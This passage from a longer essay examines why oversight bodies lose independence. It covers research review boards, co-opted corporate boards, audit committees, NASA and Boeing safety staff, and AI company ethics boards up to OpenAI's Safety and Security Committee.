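An outside board depends on its customers rather than on the university. Its legal veto is as strong as any university board's, but a sponsor that expects a refusal can take its next trial elsewhere. Several experts told GAO that for-profit boards may be more inclined to approve a study, and to do so quickly, to satisfy a client. To limit this pressure, some boards forbid members to hold shares in the company, keep sales staff out of meetings and prevent investors from seeing which studies are under review. These precautions are sensible, but experts told GAO there was little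 evidence that the recommended practices lead to more ethical decisions.

In an undercover test that GAO reported in 2009, investigators invented a medical device and sent a plan for a trial of it to three outside boards. One board approved the plan, which was a serious failure, but nobody ran the same test on university boards, so the result doesn't show which kind is better. Federal inspections don't show this either. The Food and Drug Administration inspected an average of 133 of roughly 2,300 boards a year between 2010 and 2021, and the other responsible office aimed for three or four routine inspections a year. Neither agency had ever assessed whether the boards' reviews protect the people in the studies.

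Nearly fifty years after Congress required these boards, the government could count them and check their paperwork but did not know how well they worked. Outsiders who judge AI safety committees by their charters and membership lists are in a similar position and have far fewer inspections to rely on.

### Animal research committees

In 1985 Congress extended much the same design to experiments on animals. Each research institution must have an animal care and use committee that includes a veterinarian and a person with no tie to the institution. The institution's officials cannot approve an experiment that the committee has rejected. The regulations also limit how many members may come from one administrative unit, presumably so that a single department can't dominate. But the institution's chief executive appoints the members.

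Hansen, Goodman and Chandna (2012), in *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions*, counted committee members at leading research institutions. Animal researchers made up about two-thirds of the members and more than nine in ten of the chairs. Institutional veterinarians and other employees held many of the remaining seats. Two of the three authors worked for People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, which campaigns against animal experiments, so their argument that such committees are biased towards approval deserves some caution, but the membership count is simple to check.

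The membership figures show that experts control the committee, and those experts are also insiders. Researchers on the committee will later submit their own experiments to it, so each has a reason to keep its standards tolerable, even without pressure from executives.

Plous and Herzog (2001) tested the committees' judgement in *Reliability of Protocol Reviews for Animal Research*. They had a second committee review each of 150 recent proposals from 50 randomly chosen committees. The two committees agreed no more often than chance would predict, even when the experiments involved pain or death.

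This result weakens the case for committees' expertise more than the case for their independence. If specialists were applying a shared body of knowledge, two panels should agree more often than chance would predict. Local custom and the chair's temperament may affect decisions more than people admit. The result also means that a single refusal or approval is weak evidence of whether a committee is captured, because another honest committee might well have decided the other way.

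### How a successful chief executive wins over a board

Company boards long predate ethics committees, and economists have a precise account of how boards lose independence. Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach set it out in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (1998). "Endogenously" means that the board's make-up results from the relationship between the directors and the chief executive, rather than from a fixed outside rule.

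The model works as follows:

1. The directors do not know how able the chief executive is. They start with an estimate and revise it when they see the company's results.
2. They can also monitor, which means paying some cost in time and effort to learn more. If they learn something bad enough, they replace the chief executive. More independent directors monitor harder.
3. When a seat falls vacant, the directors and the chief executive bargain, openly or tacitly, over who should fill it.
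4. After good results, the directors believe that a replacement would probably be worse. The chief executive then has something to bargain with, and can use it to get higher pay, a more agreeable director, or both.
5. The new director monitors less, so the board is less likely to discover that its good opinion has become out of date.

After poor results, the chief executive has less bargaining power and the board appoints more independent people. Independence therefore falls when the company does well and recovers after it does badly. This can happen without anyone plotting or breaking a rule, because each appointment looks reasonable to directors who want to keep a good chief executive.

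Hermalin and Weisbach (2003), in *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*, reviewed the empirical studies and found that boards do appear to change with the chief executive's bargaining power. A board's composition was related to particular decisions, such as whether to replace the chief executive and how much to pay, but not to the company's overall performance. The model offers an explanation. A company's success can leave it with a weak board, so a simple comparison between companies hides any benefit of a strong one.

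In *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, the chief executive's bargaining power comes entirely from the belief that he or she is hard to replace. OpenAI's directors faced an extreme version of that power in November 2023, when employees threatened to follow Sam Altman out of the company. The model fits a safety committee less well in how it treats company results. Its directors want the company to prosper, so good results are a fair sign that the chief executive is doing what they want. A safety committee would be wrong to relax because sales are good, since sales don't show whether the company is acting safely.

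### The co-option share

Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, turned this idea into something one can count: the co-option share, which is the number of directors appointed after the chief executive took office, divided by the size of the board. They also weighted it by tenure, because a director who has worked beside the chief executive for years may have more influence, and may be more attached, than one who arrived last month:

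$$\text{tenure-weighted share} = \frac{\text{total years served by directors appointed after the chief executive}}{\text{total years served by all directors}}$$

Suppose a board has two directors who have served for ten years and two whom the board appointed two years ago, under the present chief executive. The newer directors make up 50% of the board, but their share is only 4/24, or about 17%, when directors are weighted by years of service. The older directors still have the larger weighted share, though they would lose that advantage within a few years if one of them retired.

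Coles and colleagues studied about 1,500 large and medium-sized American companies from 1996 to 2010. On average, 69% of directors counted as independent under the usual definition, which excludes employees and people with business ties to the company. But 47% of all directors, and about half of the independent ones, had joined the board after the chief executive took office.

The main result is that poor stock returns were less likely to lead to a chief executive's dismissal on more co-opted boards. The link was clear on a board with an average share of co-opted directors, almost two-thirds weaker when that share was 32 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, and nearly absent on a fully co-opted board. Chief executives with more co-opted boards were also paid more, without a matching increase in how far their pay depended on results, and their companies spent more on buildings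 and equipment. The share of independent directors, which is the conventional measure, explained very little of this. Independent directors who joined before the chief executive were associated with tougher oversight, but those who joined later were not.

Companies rarely admit to firing a chief executive, so Coles and colleagues used a crude measure, counting everyone who left the job before the age of 60 as forced out. In the same regressions, such departures were more common under co-opted boards at any given stock return. This may be only because chief executives who are about to leave have usually served long enough to see many directors replaced. Either way, the finding is that co-opted boards respond less to bad results.

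Co-option might also be a symptom of something else, such as a strong chief executive whom any board would leave alone. To test this, the economists used the 2002 stock exchange rules that required listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short had to appoint new directors, all of whom joined under the sitting chief executive. The rules were meant to make boards more independent, but they raised the share of co-opted directors at these companies. The results were largely the same after this change imposed from outside, which makes it more likely that co-option itself weakens oversight.

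However, *The bright side of co‐opted boards* finds that companies with more co-opted boards produced more innovation, mainly because of co-opted directors who counted as independent. A board that trusts its chief executive may tolerate risky projects for longer. Shareholders might welcome that patience, but it would be a fault in a safety committee, which exists partly to stop risky projects.

### Audit committees after 2002

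The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, set stricter requirements for audit committees than for boards as a whole. Every member of a listed company's audit committee must now be independent of management. The committee, not the chief executive, hires, pays and oversees the outside auditor. It can hire its own lawyers and advisers, and the company must provide whatever money the committee decides it needs for them. The committee must also let employees send it confidential complaints about accounting. The company must disclose whether the committee includes a financial expert and, if not, explain why.

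Studies of these committees give mixed evidence on whether independent members help. In *Audit Committee, Board of Director Characteristics, and Earnings Management* (2002), April Klein used data from the early 1990s and found fewer signs of manipulated profits where independent directors held a majority of the audit committee. She found no further benefit when every member was independent, which Congress later required.

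Later studies looked beyond whether committee members were formally independent. *The Audit Committee: Management Watchdog or Personal Friend of the CEO?* (Bruynseels and Cardinaels, 2014) found weaker oversight where members knew the chief executive through clubs, charities and similar circles, but not where they knew each other from earlier work. *The Monitoring Effectiveness of Co-Opted Audit Committees* (Cassell, Myers and colleagues, 2018) applied the co-option share to audit committees and found that companies were more likely to misstate their accounts if more of the committee's members had joined under the current chief executive.

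Expertise seems to help audit committees, in contrast to the animal committees. DeFond, Hann and Hu (2005) found that share prices rose when companies appointed an accounting expert to the audit committee, but only at companies whose governance was already fairly strong. Investors may be wrong. Still, accounting has written standards and an auditor who can be sued, so a specialist can point to a rule that management has broken. AI safety has few such rules so far, so management can more easily treat a specialist's objection as one opinion among several.

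### NASA's safety offices

Unlike a committee, a safety office has full-time staff who see problems early, but it also depends entirely on its organisation. NASA lost two Space Shuttles 17 years apart, and each time an official inquiry examined why the agency's safety staff had made so little difference.

The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident of January 1986, titled its chapter on NASA's safety staff "The Silent Safety Program". On the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets warned NASA managers by telephone that cold weather could damage the rubber seals. Managers at both organisations overrode them. No safety officer took part in the call, and apparently nobody thought to invite one.

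The commission attributed this silence to reporting lines and staffing. At two of the main space centres, safety staff worked under the managers whose work they were supposed to check. NASA had cut the number of safety staff after the Moon landings. About 20 people at headquarters handled safety, reliability and quality for the whole agency, and only two of them worked on the Shuttle, each for a quarter of their time or less. The commission recommended a new safety office with authority across the agency, reporting directly to NASA's head, and NASA created one that year.

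In February 2003, Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing at launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the safety organisation had again failed to speak up. This time safety staff did attend the meetings where managers discussed the foam, but they did not press the engineers' concerns.

The reform had changed the reporting line at the top, but the safety offices at the space centres still got most of their money from the Shuttle programme, which in effect bought safety services from them. Headquarters could write policy but had no direct control over their staff. The programme had lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, and the safety offices had too few people and did too little analysis of their own to win an argument with the programme's engineers. The investigators recommended an independent technical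 authority, funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for schedule or cost.

Capture thus returned at NASA after a reform that had seemed well designed. It's hard to blame a lack of expertise, because engineers at NASA and its contractors had noticed both dangers. Those engineers had no power to stop a flight, and the people with a formal safety role either weren't invited to take part or had no budget.

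### Boeing's certifying staff

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to certify designs and tests on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees have a legal duty to the FAA, but the company pays them. The FAA used to appoint them individually and deal with them directly. Under an arrangement Boeing adopted in 2009, the company selected them and managed them in its own unit, which the FAA supervised.

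Boeing surveyed these employees in 2016, and a committee of the House of Representatives later published the results. Of those who answered, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% were worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. The company knew this two years before the first of two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in total in 2018 and 2019. One survey cannot show whether pressure was growing or whether it caused the crashes, but few other organisations have asked their own checkers about pressure so directly.

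In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each of these employees individually and ordered an outside review of safety culture at manufacturers. The expert panel reported on Boeing in February 2024 with 27 findings and 53 recommendations. It found that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had left managers fewer chances to interfere or retaliate. However, managers could still affect certifying employees' pay and their place in the order of layoffs, which is the same weakness as at NASA but at the level of individual employees.

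### What kept some of these bodies independent

Outside appointment has the best statistical support for keeping a committee independent. The research on co-opted boards covers thousands of company years and includes a rule change that the companies did not choose. But it measures dismissals, pay and investment, and a safety committee's decisions may follow a different pattern. The commercial review boards suggest that an outsider whom the client picks and can drop may be no more independent than an employee.

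*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the only experiment on the subject, which comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers and the state regulator instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. Because the experiment changed appointment, pay and checking together, we cannot tell which change made the difference. It is still strong evidence that professionals doing the same job report differently when someone else pays them.

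Most of the evidence on the effect of a separate budget alone comes from case studies. Accident investigators look for faults in the organisation that had the accident, and they might find the same faults in programmes that never lost a vehicle. The Columbia investigators did compare NASA with a more successful organisation, the US Navy's submarine service. After it lost the submarine Thresher in 1963, the Navy set up a safety programme in which technical staff outside the project managers' control decide whether a boat meets the requirements. It has never lost a submarine certified under that programme. The record is impressive, but the Navy also has strict discipline and no competitors for customers, and one can't separate the effects of these from the effect of the budget.

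Legal duty has been most effective at keeping a body in existence. Review boards have kept their veto since the 1970s, even as governments changed and investors took over much of the field, and audit committees have kept their powers since 2002. A university president cannot abolish the review board when grant money is short. There is much less evidence that a legal duty makes members willing to say no. The animal committees suggest that an institution can meet every requirement and still fill the committee with people who share its interests.

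Boeing's board had no committee for aircraft safety until 2019, after the second 737 MAX crash. In 2021 a Delaware court allowed shareholders to sue the directors for failing to oversee safety, partly because nobody on the board had been responsible for it. The case settled for $237.5 million. Directors owe the duty to oversee safety to the company, so the passengers' families could not have brought the case unless they held shares.

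## The first boards and councils at AI companies, 2014 to 2023

In the 2010s no law required AI companies to have anything like an audit committee or a research review board, so their first boards and councils existed because a founder had bargained for one or an executive thought one would be useful. DeepMind, Google, Axon and Microsoft set up bodies, most of which could only advise. The board of OpenAI's nonprofit had the power to dismiss the chief executive and used it in November 2023.

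### DeepMind's ethics board and the talks with Google

DeepMind, a London research company, negotiated its ethics board before Google bought it for $600 million in January 2014. In *DeepMind and Google* (2019), the journalist Hal Hodson described the contract behind the board, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which the two companies signed in the year before the sale. It gave a panel control of DeepMind's core technology for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a program that can do intellectual tasks at least as well as a person. Someone familiar with the deal told Hodson that it gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control of that technology. Another source said that all three founders, Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg, sat on the panel.

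The agreement gave the panel more formal authority than most later bodies got. But DeepMind's founders wanted protection from Google, and a panel they sat on could hardly check DeepMind itself. The agreement also covered AGI, which nobody had built yet, so the panel had to wait while Google, as the owner, could set budgets and move products every year.

Outsiders could check almost none of this. The public learned of the board only through a leak. Three years after the sale, The Guardian reported that DeepMind had consistently refused to say who was on it, what it discussed or whether it had officially met. In October 2017 DeepMind launched a unit to study the effects of AI on society, and Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017) noted that the unit was not the promised board. That board had reportedly met in early 2016, but its members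 were still unknown.

DeepMind's managers meanwhile asked Google for a more independent legal structure. Drawing on a Wall Street Journal story, Singh (2021) reports in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* that the options included a partial spin-out and a legal form that nonprofit groups use. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in late April 2021. From then on, an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives was to review DeepMind's work.

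Over seven years, a panel that included the founders gave way to one that the parent company's managers dominated. The founders' request for a new structure suggests that the 2014 agreement was less solid than Hodson's source believed, though they may also have wanted control over ordinary research and spending, which the agreement didn't cover. Neither company has published the agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether Google overrode it, renegotiated it or never had to test it.

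Hodson thought in 2019 that Hassabis also drew power from the loyalty of researchers who might leave if Google treated him badly. Their loyalty probably restrained Google for a while. But DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017 and relied on Alphabet to cover it, so its managers could not easily take the staff and continue elsewhere. In August 2026, some engineers still worried that the separation from Google was breaking down, according to Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026), though Google disputed this.

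### The reviewers at DeepMind Health

DeepMind's other early body was far more open. In February 2016 the company started a health division, led by Suleyman, and announced a panel of outside reviewers at the same time. The division's main product was Streams, an app that alerts doctors when a hospital patient may be developing kidney damage and that needed confidential patient records. The panel's nine founding members included Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal The Lancet, and Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament who chaired the panel (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017).

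The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel had more freedom to speak than most AI safety bodies have had since. In its second report, the panel (2018) explained that members signed no non-disclosure agreements, had broad access to the division's work and could hire outside experts at DeepMind's expense. The company required only that they publish a report every year.

For their first report, DeepMind's reviewers commissioned a legal opinion on the app's use of patient data and a security review, which found minor weaknesses that DeepMind then dealt with. The day before the report was published, Britain's Information Commissioner ruled that the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had broken data protection law by giving DeepMind patient details for testing. The reviewers also asked DeepMind to publish future contracts, and it published the next two. A year later, they complained again that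 the company was not explaining its relationship with Google.

The reviewers could not make DeepMind do anything, and this caused the panel's first known conflict. Mike Bracken, a founding member, asked Suleyman to give the reviewers the powers of non-executive directors. According to Hodson's sources, Suleyman scoffed, and Bracken quit in December 2017 because he thought the panel was more window-dressing than oversight. DeepMind said it did not recall the exchange. Huppert defended the arrangement as more radical than Bracken had expected, because the reviewers, unlike company directors, did not owe the company confidentiality.

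Huppert's reviewers could tell the public things that a director would have had to keep quiet. Unlike a director, though, they had no vote, and they couldn't choose the panel's members. Under rules agreed by 2018, the chair and a DeepMind representative nominated new reviewers, and DeepMind's head of applied AI made the final decision. Suleyman held that post, so he could reject anyone nominated to review his own division. The reviewers, who had worked unpaid, also proposed a fee of £6,157 a year and agreed to give DeepMind five working days' notice of anything they planned to publish outside the annual report.

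In June 2018, King wrote for DeepMind in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (King, 2018) that the reviewers' "robust challenges make us better". Five months later, Hassabis, Suleyman and King announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) that the Streams team would join Google. Partner hospitals had three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services. DeepMind replied to critics that no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent.

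The panel also ended, at least in its existing form. Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App* reported DeepMind's explanation that a panel focused on Britain was unlikely to suit an international business. That would be a fair reason to add members from other countries, but it doesn't explain why the business needed no panel in the meantime. The reviewers had served for two years and nine months when Google reorganised the business they reviewed, and their terms gave them no say in that decision. Management hadn't worn them down or gradually replaced them with friendlier people, although the appointment rule would have allowed such replacements.

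### Google's council of 2019

Four months later, on 26 March 2019, Google's chief legal officer, Kent Walker, announced the company's own outside body, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, at a conference in San Francisco. MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019) described it as an independent body that would review the company's projects and plans. Reuters' *Google to pull plug on AI ethics council* (2019) described its role more modestly, as providing recommendations.

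According to Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), the council's eight members would serve until the end of the year, hold four meetings and contribute to a published summary of their discussions. Google had picked all of them, including two AI researchers, Joanna Bryson and De Kai, along with a philosopher, a former diplomat, the head of a drone company and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

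The first conflict began when thousands of Google employees signed an open letter asking the company to remove James, whose views on transgender people, gay people and immigrants they objected to, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. The drone executive's seat revived worries about military work, as Inquirer's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019) noted. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew from the council. Google ended the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before its first planned meeting.

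The council is a poor example of capture, because it never had a chance to disagree with anyone, but it does show how easily Google could end it. Google could have replaced one member, let the remaining members decide, or waited a month. Instead it added a note to the original blog post saying that the council couldn't work "in the current environment" and that Google would find other ways to get outside opinions. Unlike a university with a review board, Google didn't need its council to carry out any of its plans.

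Google's employees could not appoint or remove council members, but they forced the company to close the council in about a week by making it more embarrassing to keep than to close. Many of them thought they were raising the standard of oversight, and a council the staff distrusted might have achieved little anyway. But the closure left Google with no outside council.

### Axon's board and the armed drone

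Axon makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras rather than large AI models, but its AI ethics board belongs here because it is the clearest case of an advisory board that voted against a product.

Axon set up its board in 2018 with outside specialists in AI, privacy, policing and civil liberties. For a time the board had influence. In 2019 its members advised against putting face recognition in body cameras, and Axon agreed. Axon had also committed to consulting the board, though not to following its advice.

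Axon and its board came into conflict over Project ION, a Taser that could be mounted on a drone or robot. In May 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a pilot, according to Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*, a report by members who later resigned. That month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. About a week later, Axon announced that it would develop the drone for schools and other places at risk of mass shootings, a use the board had never reviewed.

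On 6 June nine members resigned. *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (Policing Project, 2022) objects to placing armed drones in advance at possible targets and surrounding those places with cameras that stream live video. *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (Policing Project, 2022) reports that they also accused Axon of bypassing its commitment to consult them. Their own report says the board had 12 members, while *Axon Ethics Board members resign* (Henriquez, 2022) says 13. If it had 12, at least one of the nine had voted for the pilot, which would suggest that how Axon proceeded mattered to some of them as much as the drone did.

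Axon halted the Taser drone project within days. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, called it "unfortunate" that members had left before the company could address their technical questions. Barry Friedman, one of the nine members who resigned, answered that Axon would need a couple of years to build anything, so it had no reason to bypass the board. Both statements appear in Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*.

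Axon went ahead despite an 8 to 4 vote by its ethics board but stopped after members publicly resigned, which suggests that advisers who are free to speak can sometimes put pressure on management that it takes seriously. But they can resign only once, and those who did lost access to the company's plans. The board had lasted about four years in its original form. Axon later set up an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, whose role, as its name suggests, is also to advise. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reported that the company had since bought a maker of military drones.

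### Microsoft's committees and the board it shared with OpenAI

In 2017 Microsoft set up Aether, a committee of its own researchers, engineers and lawyers that advises senior executives on AI. Eric Horvitz, who then ran one of Microsoft's research laboratories, said in 2018 that the company had given up significant sales on the committee's advice. He named no customers or sums, so nobody outside the company could check this. In 2019 Microsoft added the Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's internal rules and reviews sensitive uses of its products.

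Both bodies outlasted every outside panel described so far. One reason may be that management can reject an internal committee's advice without the public hearing about it. An employee on Aether who thinks management has ignored good advice can complain to colleagues, change jobs or let it go. None of this ends the committee, and little of it reaches the press. An internal committee's survival is therefore weak evidence of its independence.

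Microsoft and OpenAI shared a more ambitious body, the Deployment Safety Board, to review new models before release. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and put its models into its own products. Microsoft has written that the two companies set up the board's processes in 2021, well before any law or outside commitment required them. They defined levels of capability that would trigger a review. Microsoft says they have used the process for several advanced models, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

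Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without telling them and before the board had cleared the model. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the investigation behind these claims, which Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in The New Yorker, drawing on internal documents and more than 100 interviews.

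Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* adds that Altman did not share the information and that this may have contributed to his dismissal. It also reports that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed allegations in the investigation, so the report of the India test remains unconfirmed.

Microsoft's statement and the report can both be true. The board may have reviewed GPT-4 properly before its official release, months after a test that skipped the review. If so, the weakness was in enforcement. The board could only review what someone brought to it. One of the two companies already had the model running on its own servers, and nobody had the authority over both companies to stop the test. Engineers with access to a model can start a test in an afternoon, whereas an armed drone takes years to build. A board that reviews models needs a way to find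 out that a test has begun, and this board apparently had no effective one.

### Who sat on OpenAI's board

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs of its board. Musk left in early 2018. In 2019, OpenAI added a for-profit company, capped its investors' returns, gave them no vote in electing directors, and barred most directors from holding shares in it. According to Time, Altman had helped design this structure to protect the work from commercial pressure.

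By 2019 three employees sat on OpenAI's board: Altman, now chief executive; Greg Brockman, who chaired it; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The outsiders included Adam D'Angelo, who ran Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Reid Hoffman, an investor; and Holden Karnofsky, whose foundation had given OpenAI $30 million. In 2021 Karnofsky left and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, joined. By the start of 2023 outsiders held six of the nine seats.

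| | OpenAI employees | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever | D'Angelo, Hoffman, Hurd, McCauley, Toner, Zilis |
| 17 November 2023, before the dismissal | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever | D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner |
| End of November 2023 | None | D'Angelo, Summers, Taylor |
| March 2024 | Altman | D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, Simo, Summers, Taylor |

Three outsiders left OpenAI's board during 2023. Hoffman had investments in other AI companies, Will Hurd ran for president, and Shivon Zilis was an executive at Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, while Musk was starting a competitor to OpenAI. Their departures left outsiders without a majority, and the remaining six directors reportedly could not agree on replacements.

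In Hermalin and Weisbach's model of company boards, a successful chief executive can use a vacancy to bargain for friendlier directors. Altman had rarely been in a stronger position, because ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had become enormously popular. The remaining outside directors didn't give way, but they couldn't appoint anyone either. If they thought the next appointments would probably go against them, they had a reason to act while the board was still evenly split.

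OpenAI's board had three employees and three outsiders, so the outsiders could not dismiss Altman on their own. Sutskever gave them the fourth vote. As an employee with shares and the company's leading researcher, he had far more to lose than they did.

Of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman, only Toner had joined the board after he became chief executive in 2019. Coles and colleagues would have expected directors who mostly predated the chief executive to be more willing to dismiss him. A single case can't confirm their finding, and Toner was as critical of Altman as anyone despite joining later.

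### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November the four directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, heard about the decision only shortly before the public did.

The directors faced pressure from employees, investors and Microsoft. OpenAI was about to let employees sell shares at a valuation of more than $80 billion, and a collapse would have made those shares worth little. Venture capital investors pressed for Altman's return. On Monday Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman and offered jobs to anyone who followed them. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned.

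The employees who signed the letter also complained that the directors had told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. This was a defensible reading of the nonprofit's purpose, because its duty was to humanity and not to the business. But the board was asking several hundred people to give up their jobs and a good deal of money for reasons it wouldn't explain.

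Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. In exchange for the directors' departure, Altman and Brockman stayed off the new board for the time being, and Altman accepted an inquiry into his conduct. In March 2024, after the inquiry, Altman rejoined the board and three new outside directors joined it.

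### The directors' account and the law firm's

Toner gave her reasons in an interview in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. She said he had also given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions, which made it nearly impossible to know how well those processes worked. After she co-wrote a paper he disliked, she said, he tried to push her off the board by misleading other directors. She said each incident had an innocent explanation, but together they meant the directors could no longer believe what he told them.

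The new board had hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but not the report itself. According to the summary, the directors dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that they had moved too quickly, without warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond.

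These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The law firm found that no dangerous product had prompted the decision, and Toner never claimed that one had. She complained that the directors couldn't oversee safety if they couldn't rely on what the chief executive told them. The dispute was about both trust and safety oversight, and treating them as separate makes the dismissal look more personal than it may have been.

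Neither Toner nor WilmerHale was neutral, since Toner had lost her seat and the firm's client was a board that had taken office as part of Altman's return. The firm's finding that the old board had acted within its powers is more convincing because it did little to help the new one. The finding about safety is harder to judge without the full report.

### Why the power to dismiss did not hold

Each advisory body failed when it became inconvenient and the company went around it or closed it, usually without breaking any rule. If the votes had been binding, at least one company, Axon, could not have gone ahead after losing 8 to 4.

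OpenAI's directors had the authority that Bracken had wanted for the reviewers at DeepMind Health, and much more. Even the lawyers hired by their successors agreed that the directors could dismiss the chief executive. But the dismissal could last only if employees kept working and OpenAI kept receiving money and computing power. Microsoft supplied most of both, held a licence to OpenAI's technology and was ready to hire its employees. If the directors had refused to give in, they would have controlled a nonprofit with almost no staff.

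At DeepMind, Hassabis had the loyalty of his researchers, as Altman did at OpenAI, but he failed to win autonomy from Google. Alphabet owned DeepMind, paid for its losses and ran the computers it needed, so Alphabet could wait. OpenAI's directors owned nothing that their opponents needed. The side with the money and the computers prevailed in both disputes, although formal authority lay with Alphabet at DeepMind and with the losing directors at OpenAI.

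Some of the blame may belong to the directors rather than the structure. They had prepared no public explanation, hadn't sounded out Microsoft, had no lasting replacement ready, and went through two interim chief executives in three days. If, on the first day, they had given a detailed account of Altman's conduct, they might have kept some of the staff. I doubt it would have been enough, because the employees' shares would have been at risk however well the board explained itself. Toner and McCauley came to a similar view in an article in The Economist, quoted by Time, writing that self-regulation without outside oversight would prove unenforceable, "especially under the pressure of immense profit incentives".

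The kind of power a board had also mattered. A university review board can refuse one study without removing the researcher, so each refusal is a small event and the people affected soon move on. OpenAI's directors had legal control of the whole organisation, but they used it to make one enormous decision. Few employees would have resigned if the directors had delayed a single model by two months. To do that, the directors would have needed to know what the company was about to release, and by Toner's account they had not known about ChatGPT in advance.

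The November crisis also only partly fits the idea that technical experts gain control of safety bodies. OpenAI's researchers and engineers settled the dispute from outside the boardroom, in favour of the chief executive. Their expertise gave them power because the company couldn't replace them. Michels had made a similar argument about party officials. The one leading researcher on the board first voted against management, then joined his colleagues in asking for Altman's return.

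In December 2023 OpenAI published a new safety framework. According to ETV Bharat, it lets the company's leaders decide whether to release a model and lets the board reverse their decisions. This power was smaller than the power of dismissal but probably easier to use. The board then consisted of D'Angelo and two newcomers appointed as part of the deal for Altman's return.

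## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, 2024 to 2026

The failed dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 showed that the OpenAI directors' power to remove the chief executive was too drastic to use in practice. In May 2024 the company set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which has a narrower job. It deals with models and safeguards, and leaves the choice of chief executive to the full board. OpenAI has changed the committee three times since.

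| Version | Members | Led by | Power | Parent body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Four directors, including Altman, and five heads of technical teams | The four directors | Recommend measures to the full board | Board of the OpenAI nonprofit |
| September 2024 | Adam D'Angelo, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Nicole Seligman | Kolter | Delay a release until OpenAI deals with safety concerns | Board of the OpenAI nonprofit |
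| October 2025 | No change announced | Kolter | Require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it | Board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit's new name |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano joins | Kolter | As in October 2025 | Board of the OpenAI Foundation |

### From nine members to four

OpenAI announced the committee on 28 May 2024, after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its Superalignment team, left in mid-May. OpenAI disbanded the team, which had worked on preventing long-term disaster from advanced AI, and spread its work across the company. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reported. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied on 18 May that it was fine if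 safety work delayed releases.

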